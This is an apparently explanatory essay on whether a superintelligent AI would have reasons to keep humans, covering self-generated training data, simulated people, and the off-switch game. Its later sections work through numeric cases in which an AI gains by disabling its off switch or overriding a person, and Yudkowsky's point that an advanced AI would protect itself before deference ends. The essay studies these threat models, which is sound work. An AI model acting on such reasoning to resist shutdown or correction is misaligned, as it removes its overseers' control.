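*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek scored only its model's final answers because a second model grading each step could have rewarded steps that merely looked correct. Trained this way, DeepSeek's model learned to notice and fix its own errors partway through an answer.

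People still had to collect the questions and answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tried to remove this dependence too in *Absolute Zero* (2025). In their system, a single model invents small programming puzzles and tries to solve them. A puzzle might involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program to fit some examples. Running the code in Python determines the right answer.

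The proposer's reward depends on how hard the puzzle is for the solver. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − s, but it receives nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. For example, the proposer receives 0.75 for a puzzle the solver gets right two times in eight, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times in eight. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the proper format, and −1 for an answer that breaks the format.

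The researchers applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on questions that people had selected. Some of what it learned from programming also carried over to mathematics, where its average rose by 15.2 points.

The title overstates the result, however, because "zero data" applies only to the second stage of training. The starting model, from the Qwen family, had already learned from human text. Models trained on human-selected mathematics problems also did better on mathematics, with one averaging 45.8 against this system's 39.1. When the researchers started from a Llama model instead, their method improved its overall score by 3.2 points, while a method with human-selected problems improved it by 4.5. In 2025, self-made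 puzzles could replace much of the human contribution, but human-selected problems still had advantages.

Zhao and colleagues mention another reason for letting machines set their own tasks. A system that had surpassed people might learn little from problems people wrote, just as the model in their experiment learns nothing from a puzzle it always solves. If they are right, human-written problems would become less valuable as AI systems improved, even if people kept supplying them for free.

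### Feedback from people and from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalise from such results in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), predicting that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They think the most useful human data will soon run out and that copying people cannot produce new discoveries. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more, using software that checks every step.

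"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of human data. A system that learned only from the experts of five thousand years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that learned only from the experts of three hundred years ago would reason like Newton. People moved beyond those ideas by testing them against the world. A system that cannot do the same, however clever, would be limited to what people already believe.

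This supports a continuing need for new observations, but not necessarily from people. Silver and Sutton list many signals that a system could learn from. Some, such as energy consumption, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material, come from instruments. Others, such as exam results, hunger, pain and whether someone enjoyed a cake, require people or at least some living creature. An AI would need the second kind only if its goal involved people, so one developing a stronger alloy could manage with the first.

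They also distinguish an expert's opinion of a plan from a report of how the plan turned out. If a dietitian rates a recipe before anyone has tried it, the system cannot discover a good recipe that the dietitian underrates. It can if people eat the food and say how they feel. Such reports are closer to the argument from mistakes, in which the valuable part is what happens to people when they act.

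Sutton has since gone further, joining his former student Khurram Javed in calling synthetic data "a big mistake" on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that because the world is so much more complex than any simulator, a system has to keep correcting its model for as long as it acts. Dekan made a similar point about human society, but Sutton and Javed apply it to the whole world and propose that the machine learn about it for itself.

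Both men now have companies to promote. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, and The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that he aims to build a superintelligence without relying on language models. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable energy source. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that investors valued the company at $5 billion by September 2026. The valuation shows investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the method will work outside games and mathematics.

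People were still useful in DeepSeek's own work. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished model, R1, the company added a small set of examples that people had helped design. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that these improved its performance as well as its style. Where no reliable automatic check existed, DeepSeek used human annotation and kept the reinforcement learning short. Its last stage of training also used models of human preference to reward helpful and safe answers, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes.

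Some of this human input made the model more useful to people without making it more capable. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, the model performed slightly worse, but readers could follow its reasoning more easily. A company with customers will accept that trade, but an AI with no human readers would have no reason to.

### What people still supply in late 2026

AI laboratories still pay for human judgment. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a company that finds experts for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that came from companies that build AI models. These figures come from The Information's report on a financial document, as cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.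 The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

This spending is good evidence that human data still has value, since laboratories would be unlikely to spend so much on something they could generate for less. But the work has little to do with learning from human mistakes, because the laboratories are paying for people who can recognise the model's mistakes. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes contractors who write prompts, assess a model's reasoning and grade its answers. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* adds that experts write problems hard enough to make the model fail and then correct its answers.

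The number of people involved is also small. Mercor's chief executive puts its network at just over 100,000 experts. Even if an AI needed all of them, and several times as many from Mercor's competitors, that need alone would give it a reason to keep those experts working, but not to keep everyone else around.

Mercor itself is preparing for a change in how AI is trained. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software environments in which an AI can practise a task and find out whether it has succeeded. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace part of human feedback. For now, people have to design them, and a badly designed environment would teach the wrong lesson repeatedly. But one good environment can supply practice indefinitely, whereas human feedback requires someone, such as a lawyer, to read every new answer.

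AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also generate data through ordinary use. When an agent's code crashes or a website rejects its form, the record shows what failed without anyone having to watch. Silver and Sutton observe that coding and tool use already depend increasingly on this kind of feedback. Other failures are discovered only when a user complains. For example, an agent might book a flight to the right city on the right day but to the wrong airport for the traveller, and the airline's system would still record a success. Shumailov and colleagues expected data from genuine human use of AI to become more valuable because the internet would fill with AI-generated text. Neither paper measures how much such records improve a model.

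AI systems also generate training data. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs outnumber the human proofs it started with by a thousand to one. Most proofs are not discoveries, though, so their number is a poor measure of new mathematics. They can be used as training data because a program verified them. Training on a hundred million unverified AI-written essays on ethics might cause model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models.

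In mathematics, people are finding it harder to identify mistakes that AI models make. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and has received an answer in half an hour. This is one man's experience, and problems in law or medicine may remain difficult for models for longer. But if it becomes common, fewer people will be able to teach a laboratory's model anything new, at least in subjects where a program can check the answer.

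## Whether simulations or other artificial minds could replace people

An AI might still learn from watching people who can no longer correct its work, just as a doctor can learn from the illness of a patient who knows no medicine. But it would need real people for this only if there were no good substitute. It might learn as much about human behaviour from simulated people, and if it wanted new ideas instead, it might get them from artificial minds that are nothing like ours.

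### Objects that nobody can summarise

Dekan's argument in *AI Needs Us?* relies partly on Kolmogorov complexity and the suggestion that no program shorter than a human life could reproduce that life.

Being incompressible would not make a life unusual. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs are at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 has a program that saves ten digits or more. Nearly all strings are incompressible in this sense. A computer can still copy an incompressible file perfectly, but it can't summarise the file without losing something.

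The physicist Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth would suit Dekan better. Roughly, it measures how long an object's shortest program takes to run. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. A living thing may be deep, since evolution took billions of years to produce it and there may be no quick way to get the same result. By this standard people are more remarkable than coin tosses, but an AI could also set out to make something deep.

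Dekan's other idea is computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes in which nobody can skip a step. The digits of pi, which one of Dekan's readers offered as a rival to humanity, are similar because someone has to compute them.

However, irreducibility doesn't require the original system to take the steps itself. If a program needs a billion steps, a chip that runs twice as fast will finish in half the time without skipping any. To simulate human society this way, an AI would need an enormous computer and a precise description of society's starting state. It may never have either, but whether that matters depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

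Dekan also raises a moral problem, which he takes from the novelist Iain M. Banks. Simulated people who behaved realistically might be conscious, in which case switching them off would kill them. This would restrain an AI that cared about them, but an AI that didn't could save the data and then switch them off.

### How quickly a small error grows

Dekan's billiards example illustrates chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later. He says a bystander's gravity matters by the ninth collision, while Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* gives the sixth or seventh. A rough calculation shows how both could be right.

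Suppose each ball is 5.7 cm wide, rolls 57 cm between collisions and hits the next ball nearly head-on. If a ball arrives e centimetres to one side of its proper path, the line joining the two balls' centres turns by about e/5.7 radians. The struck ball leaves along that line, so after 57 cm it is off course by 57 × e/5.7 = 10e centimetres, and the error grows tenfold with each collision.

The gravity of a 75 kg person standing a metre away accelerates the first ball sideways at about five billionths of a metre per second squared. At one metre per second, the ball takes 0.57 seconds to reach the first collision, and by then the person's gravity has moved it about a millionth of a millimetre. The error grows to a thousandth of a millimetre at the fourth collision, a millimetre at the seventh and 10 cm at the ninth, where the ball misses. If the balls roll three times as far between collisions,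 each collision multiplies the error by thirty and the ball misses at the sixth.

More precise measurement helps surprisingly little. In the first version, someone who measures the starting positions a million times more precisely can predict only six more collisions.

Korsch and Zimmer's *Chaotic Billiards* describes a single particle moving without friction on tables of different shapes. Its path is regular on some tables and thoroughly irregular on others, but typically the two are mixed. Human affairs seem mixed too. For example, we can predict that a city's morning trains will be full, but not which couples will quarrel tonight.

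Chaos also causes a difficulty for Dekan. If a tiny disturbance determines how something turns out, an observer learns little about the next case, which will have a different disturbance. Knowing where a ball stopped in one game doesn't help predict where it will stop in the next. People are worth watching only if they are hard to predict yet regular enough for the AI to use what it learns.

If an AI could not predict people exactly, that would give it a reason to keep them only if it wanted exact predictions, which it could do without for most purposes.

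### When a sample is enough

If a bank has 10,000 borrowers, each with a 3 per cent chance of defaulting this year, and the defaults are unrelated, it can expect about 300 defaults. In nineteen years out of twenty, the actual number will be within about 35 of that. The bank can use this estimate to set an interest rate without knowing which borrowers will default. For this kind of purpose, an AI needs simulated people who make each choice as often as real people do, but they don't have to match particular individuals.

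If the proportions are wrong, running more simulations won't correct them. Suppose a simulated opinion poll is always five percentage points off. A random sample of 100 real people, asked a question that divides them evenly, also has a typical error of about five points. So 100 real people would be about as accurate as a billion simulated ones, and 10,000 would reduce the typical error to half a point. One of Dekan's readers remarked that even a working simulation has to be checked against the original. This is a good reason to keep some people, but apparently thousands would be enough.

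Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose some kind of social collapse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. There is a 74 per cent chance that three centuries of records would contain no example. An AI with only such records couldn't distinguish this danger from one a hundred times rarer. It could use them to simulate a million years and learn nothing new about the real risk. The bank is in a similar position, because a kind of crash it has never seen could make thousands of borrowers default together.

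Rare events are probably the best support for Dekan's conclusion, though he mentions them only briefly. However, an AI that watched one society would wait a thousand years, on average, to see a single collapse of this kind, so it would learn faster from many societies at once. A reader of Dekan's post imagined thousands of planets where real people live under artificial skies, as in the film *The Truman Show*. That would preserve humanity, but not many of us would choose to live that way.

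### People as a source of outside surprise

The blog post *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* gives a different version of the argument. An AI that relied too much on its own models might drift from reality without noticing. People are partly independent of the AI, so they would surprise it, and those surprises would show where its models fail. The post concedes that this reason would weaken as simulations improved.

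A surprise doesn't always mean that a model is wrong, though. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that any given shopper will buy tea rather than coffee. If three in ten shoppers buy coffee, each of them is a small surprise, but the model is right. If half of all shoppers buy coffee, the model is wrong, and a sample of a hundred would be enough to show it.

That fault would also be in the AI's model of shoppers. To find out whether it has misunderstood earthquakes, the AI should study earthquakes. Weather, bacteria and broken machinery are also independent of the AI's models, so it could correct those models by observing any of them. People add something these don't, mainly because they lie, change the rules and behave differently when someone is watching. An AI that expected to meet other intelligent beings might want practice dealing with such behavior.

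### How well machines imitate people

Researchers have started to measure how closely a language model can imitate particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five social science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the main measures, so the researchers could see how consistent each person was over time.

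The researchers have since revised the study and now use Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. They gave the model information about one person at a time and told it to answer as that person. The table shows how often different methods matched people's original answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| Source of the answers | Matches with the person's first answers |
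|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Model given age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given both, and trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude scored 72.8 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for the people themselves. Giving the most common answer every time, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scores 59.3 per cent. Claude therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own score. With only a random fifth of the interview, it still scored 67.1 per cent.

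The simulations did much worse at predicting people's choices in economic games, such as one where players decide how much of a sum of money to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to whatever earned the most money, and more information about the person did not fix this.

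This is an important weakness if an AI is meant to learn from human mistakes, because the simulated people acted sensibly in a setting where real people did not. Still, giving up money isn't always a mistake, since some people want to share.

The simulations were better at predicting which experimental treatments would have large effects. Across the five experiments, simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. The simulated survey answers also varied less than the real ones. Park and colleagues tested people over two weeks, mostly on opinions they already held, so these results provide little evidence of how well a simulation could predict someone's response to a war or a new religion ten years later.

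Another project tried to model people in general. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama with further training on psychology experiments. The data covered more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers trained Centaur on data from nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

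Their scores imply that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did better than Llama in situations that were absent from Centaur's training data. In one test, the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. In another, they tested Centaur on logical reasoning, having kept all such studies out of its training data.

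In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether the model was using the instructions for each task. They deleted the instructions from the four tasks on which it did best, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. Then they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A model that followed the new instructions would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur again beat the specialised models on every task. When they deleted everything except the list of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

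Centaur did worse in each of these tests than with the proper instructions, so it was using the instructions to some extent. But much of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice. Science (2025) reported other complaints, including that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and react at superhuman speed.

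*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system can produce the same behaviour as people by a process other than human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced it. An AI that only wanted forecasts might ignore these objections while conditions stayed the same, but it would have to consider them in new conditions, because a pattern in people's past choices may not last once their reasons for choosing have changed.

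### Whether people are the best means to anything

Yudkowsky and Soares think most versions of the preservation argument fail even without considering simulations. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they give the example of an AI that values symmetry. It might not spare us for our symmetrical bodies or the many wheels we make, because it could rearrange the atoms in our bodies into something more symmetrical, or turn our cities into factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

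Suppose the AI values symmetry and, by its odd standard, humans rank very highly. It still has no reason to favour the people alive now. It could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better specimens, and store them wherever they took up the least space. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same reasoning applies to an AI that values truth or beauty, but that the mistake is harder to see there because those words sound pleasant.

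One of Dekan's readers similarly argued that whatever an AI found interesting, it could design something more interesting than humanity, which merely happens to exist, as rocks and stars do. The reader made an exception for purposes that refer to humanity or to the past.

Symmetry can be defined without mentioning people, so there is no reason to expect people to be the best example of it. But an AI that wants to know how people behave can't learn that from crystals. It might still prefer a smaller or more convenient population to the present one, but breeding people for convenience would change the behaviour it wanted to study. The objection is therefore very strong against general goals such as truth, but weaker against an interest in human beings as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that few AIs are likely to have that interest, and Dekan's post doesn't show otherwise.

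### Whether artificial minds would be varied enough

Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether people might also be useful as advisers who think differently from the AI. They argue that even if a superintelligence benefited from different points of view, it could design a range of minds that would be far more diverse than humans and use much less energy.

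Current language models are not very promising as replacements for people, because they tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, based on 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar each pair was, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family produced the same sentence word for word.

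These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a varied set of answers would score. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they now say in their paper that this only indicates the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, simply because they had the same subject and a similar style.

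Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of all pairs did. So the models repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

Nobody has shown that people would do better. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

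When they also reworded the request to tell the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers became much more varied by the numerical measures. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

None of this disproves Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because today's models have learned from much of the same human writing, while a superintelligence could build minds with different senses, memories and aims. But more minds don't guarantee more variety. If the errors of a million artificial advisers had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much information as two independent advisers. With the correlation of 0.01 assumed earlier for people, the limit was about a hundred.

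The AI would therefore have to design advisers that made different mistakes. This might be difficult, because it could give them all a mistaken assumption it didn't know it had. People would be a useful check because the AI didn't design them, but only if they were right often enough to be worth consulting.

### Adding a person to a machine

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a person and an AI playing chess together now do better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. They add that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone.

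This can happen even though the doctor is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the doctor is right 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 67.5 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 2.5 per cent. They disagree in the remaining 30 per cent, and the AI is right in three quarters of those disagreements.

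The doctor has useful knowledge, but it helps the team only if someone can tell when to trust it. Settling every one of these disagreements correctly would raise the team's score to 97.5 per cent, while settling them by coin toss would give a score of only 82.5 per cent. To do better than the AI alone, the team would have to pick the right side more than three times in four.

People may become better at judging when to overrule an AI. If they don't, human advice will become less useful in each subject where AI overtakes people, even if the advisers know as much as before.

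## Learning what people want from what they get wrong

People might remain useful advisers on what they want, even to a machine that surpasses them at everything else. A superintelligence could know more medicine than any doctor and still not know whether a particular patient would give up a year of life to be in less pain. If the AI's purpose is to give people what they want, it has a reason to consult them and to study their choices, including the bad ones.

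### Russell's proposal

In the 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests three principles for designing AI. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them by observing the choices people make.

Russell was responding to an older problem. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, even if nobody programmed it to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off. But a robot that aims to serve people and isn't sure how can have a reason to keep the switch working. If a person reaches for the switch, the robot is probably about to do something the person doesn't want, and switching it off would prevent that.

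*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0. The robot counts the person's gains and losses as its own.

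Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The gain of 4 is the value of the information the person's decision provides.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The result depends on the person having a reason for pressing the switch. If lightning switched the robot off 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once for an average of 2.

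### When the person is sometimes wrong

If the person is wrong with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2, the value of acting at once, only if e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the AI would be wrong to act. In general, if the possible gain and loss are the same size and the AI would otherwise act, deferring is better only if the person's error rate is below the AI's.

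The better the AI understands what people want, the harder this condition is to meet.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When a mistake would do much more harm than a success would do good, people can remain worth asking for longer as an AI improves. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good but loses 100 if it is bad, and the AI is 99 per cent sure that it is good. Acting at once is worth 8.9 on average. Deferring to a person who errs at rate e is worth 9.9 − 10.9e, which is higher if the person is wrong less than about 9 per cent of the time. The AI would therefore benefit from asking someone who is wrong eight times as often as it is, because its own rare mistakes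 cause such large losses.

At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's judgment is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

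Designers can't solve this by making the AI as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful.

The AI may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code written for 1.0 gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. Code written for 2.0 gains 5 on version 2.0 but crashes version 1.0, for a loss of 5.

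If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the pair gain 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they gain 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the person's goals and is helping someone perfectly rational should sometimes go ahead without permission. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the person more information makes the assistant ask less often.

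### Reading preferences from imperfect choices

The AI has to distinguish a person's mistakes from their preferences before it can tell how often the person is wrong. Researchers call the general task of working out a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

In a common model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(b × u), where u is how much the person values the option and b is how reliably they choose what they value. They choose at random when b is 0 and nearly always choose the best option when b is very large. With two options whose values differ by d, the chance of picking the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−b × d)).

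In the off-switch example, going ahead and stopping differ in value by 10. A person with b = 0.1 would make the wrong decision about 27 per cent of the time, so waiting would be worth about 3.3. If b fell below about 0.04, the robot would do better to act at once.

In this model, mistakes can reveal something that perfect choices would hide. Someone who never erred would choose tea over coffee every time, whether they liked it slightly better or very much better. But if someone with b = 1 chooses tea 73 per cent of the time, the difference in value is about 1, and if they choose it 95 per cent of the time, the difference is about 3. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2021 demonstration that human irrationality can help an observer infer what people want, provided the observer models it correctly. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback,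 which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.)

The condition about correct modelling is hard to meet. Suppose a chess player moves his queen to a square where his opponent can take it, and loses the game. An observer starts out 95 per cent sure that he is trying to win, but allows a 5 per cent chance that he is trying to lose, perhaps to please a child. A player trying to lose would make this move 30 per cent of the time.

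If the observer takes him for an expert, who would make this blunder only once in a thousand times when trying to win, the observer should be 94 per cent sure that he wanted to lose. If the observer takes him for a beginner, who would make it one time in five, the observer should be 93 per cent sure that he was trying to win. An AI that wanted to help a beginner but mistook him for an expert would therefore help him lose.

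An AI that correctly judged a chess player's ability could learn more from his blunder than from a good move. If he lost his queen right after taking a pawn with it, he probably wanted the pawn and didn't look one move further ahead. He needs somebody to point out threats, which the AI would have found much harder to tell from a game he happened to play well.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The exp model treats errors as random slips, but many human errors are systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an observer who assumes random slips will think they want to smoke. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that allows for false beliefs and temptation.

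They represent temptation by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in thirty days is worth 3.23 and $110 in thirty-one days is worth 3.44, so the person prefers to wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day comes, the person will change their mind and take the $100.

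In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. A model that expects efficient behaviour can explain both walks only as random error. The program infers that Alice didn't foresee the temptation and that Beth did. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, the program also considers that she may have been going there without knowing it was closed.

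The program can conclude that someone prefers the option they choose less often. After seeing a person choose doughnuts twice and the café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Without temptation in the model, it inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The researchers also showed the walks to 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café, and these people also rated temptation as the best explanation. This agreement is a good sign, though the situations were simple and the researchers had told the program in advance what kinds of mistake to look for.

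Later programs look for other kinds of mistakes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and uses a person's actions to estimate what they have forgotten. It assumes that the person and the program both know how the surrounding world works, and it acknowledges that its model of memory is probably too simple for real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer people's biases by taking into account what they pay attention to.

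People also improve with practice. A chess beginner who loses his queen in January may play well by December, and an observer who assumed his ability was constant could not explain his play in both months. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error usually assumed that people's behaviour followed a fixed pattern, and studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning how to get it.

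An assistant can also use this kind of inference. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. A standard reinforcement learning method could build the house when given the design but had difficulty without it. The researchers therefore extended DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero to separate predicting from acting. They hope that similar methods will replace RLHF in training language models, since an assistant that aims at the person's real goal has no reason to seek approval by deception. It isn't clear, though, that a person's wishes for their own life are as definite as the design of a Minecraft house.

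### What behaviour cannot settle

More data and better models of error will not remove all the ambiguity. In the exp model, choices depend only on b multiplied by the difference in value, so someone with b = 1 and a difference of 1 behaves exactly like someone with b = 0.5 and a difference of 2. The problem is worse if b can be negative, because a person who wants tea and usually chooses it makes the same choices as one who wants coffee and usually chooses tea by mistake.

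Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a set of preferences and a planner, the process that turns those preferences into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, as long as the planner is odd enough. The chess player might want to win but play badly. He might want nothing at all and move out of habit, or want to make exactly the moves he made, in which case he played perfectly. He might also want to lose but be so bad at losing that he makes the same moves as someone who wants to win and plays badly.

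Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the ordinary account of the player. Once an AI has a description of his behaviour, adding that he wants nothing takes almost no extra information, and reversing both his preferences and his planner takes very little more. But a sensible account of a real person has to include details such as why an irrelevant number shown beforehand affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore offer the plausible conjecture that the sensible account will be more complicated than the silly ones.

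The proof assumes that the AI can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly. This matters for the preservation argument because the ambiguity would remain even if simulations of people were flawless. Watching more people wouldn't remove it either. Asking them helps only if the AI knows how to interpret their answers, since speech is also behaviour and the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

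Yet people often agree about what someone was trying to do and where they went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as sensible, and that they did not get these from observation alone. An AI's designers would need to give it similar assumptions. Once it had them, it wouldn't need people to keep providing them.

Nine years later, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as having no unique solution, because many rewards can produce the same behaviour. Researchers have got better at inferring preferences under stated assumptions about how people go wrong, but they have not found a way to do so without those assumptions.

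### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that an AI would stop deferring once it had learned what it could, a problem known as fully updated deference. A sufficiently advanced AI would also foresee this and have a reason to protect itself before then.

Suppose the AI in the off-switch example could disable its switch, watch the person for a week, and find out for certain whether the action was good. It would then act only in the good cases, which is worth 6. Deferring to a person who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5, so the AI would do better to disable the switch first and learn afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore sets three conditions for deference: the AI has the right amount of doubt, the person's decisions are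 informative, and the AI has no other source of information.

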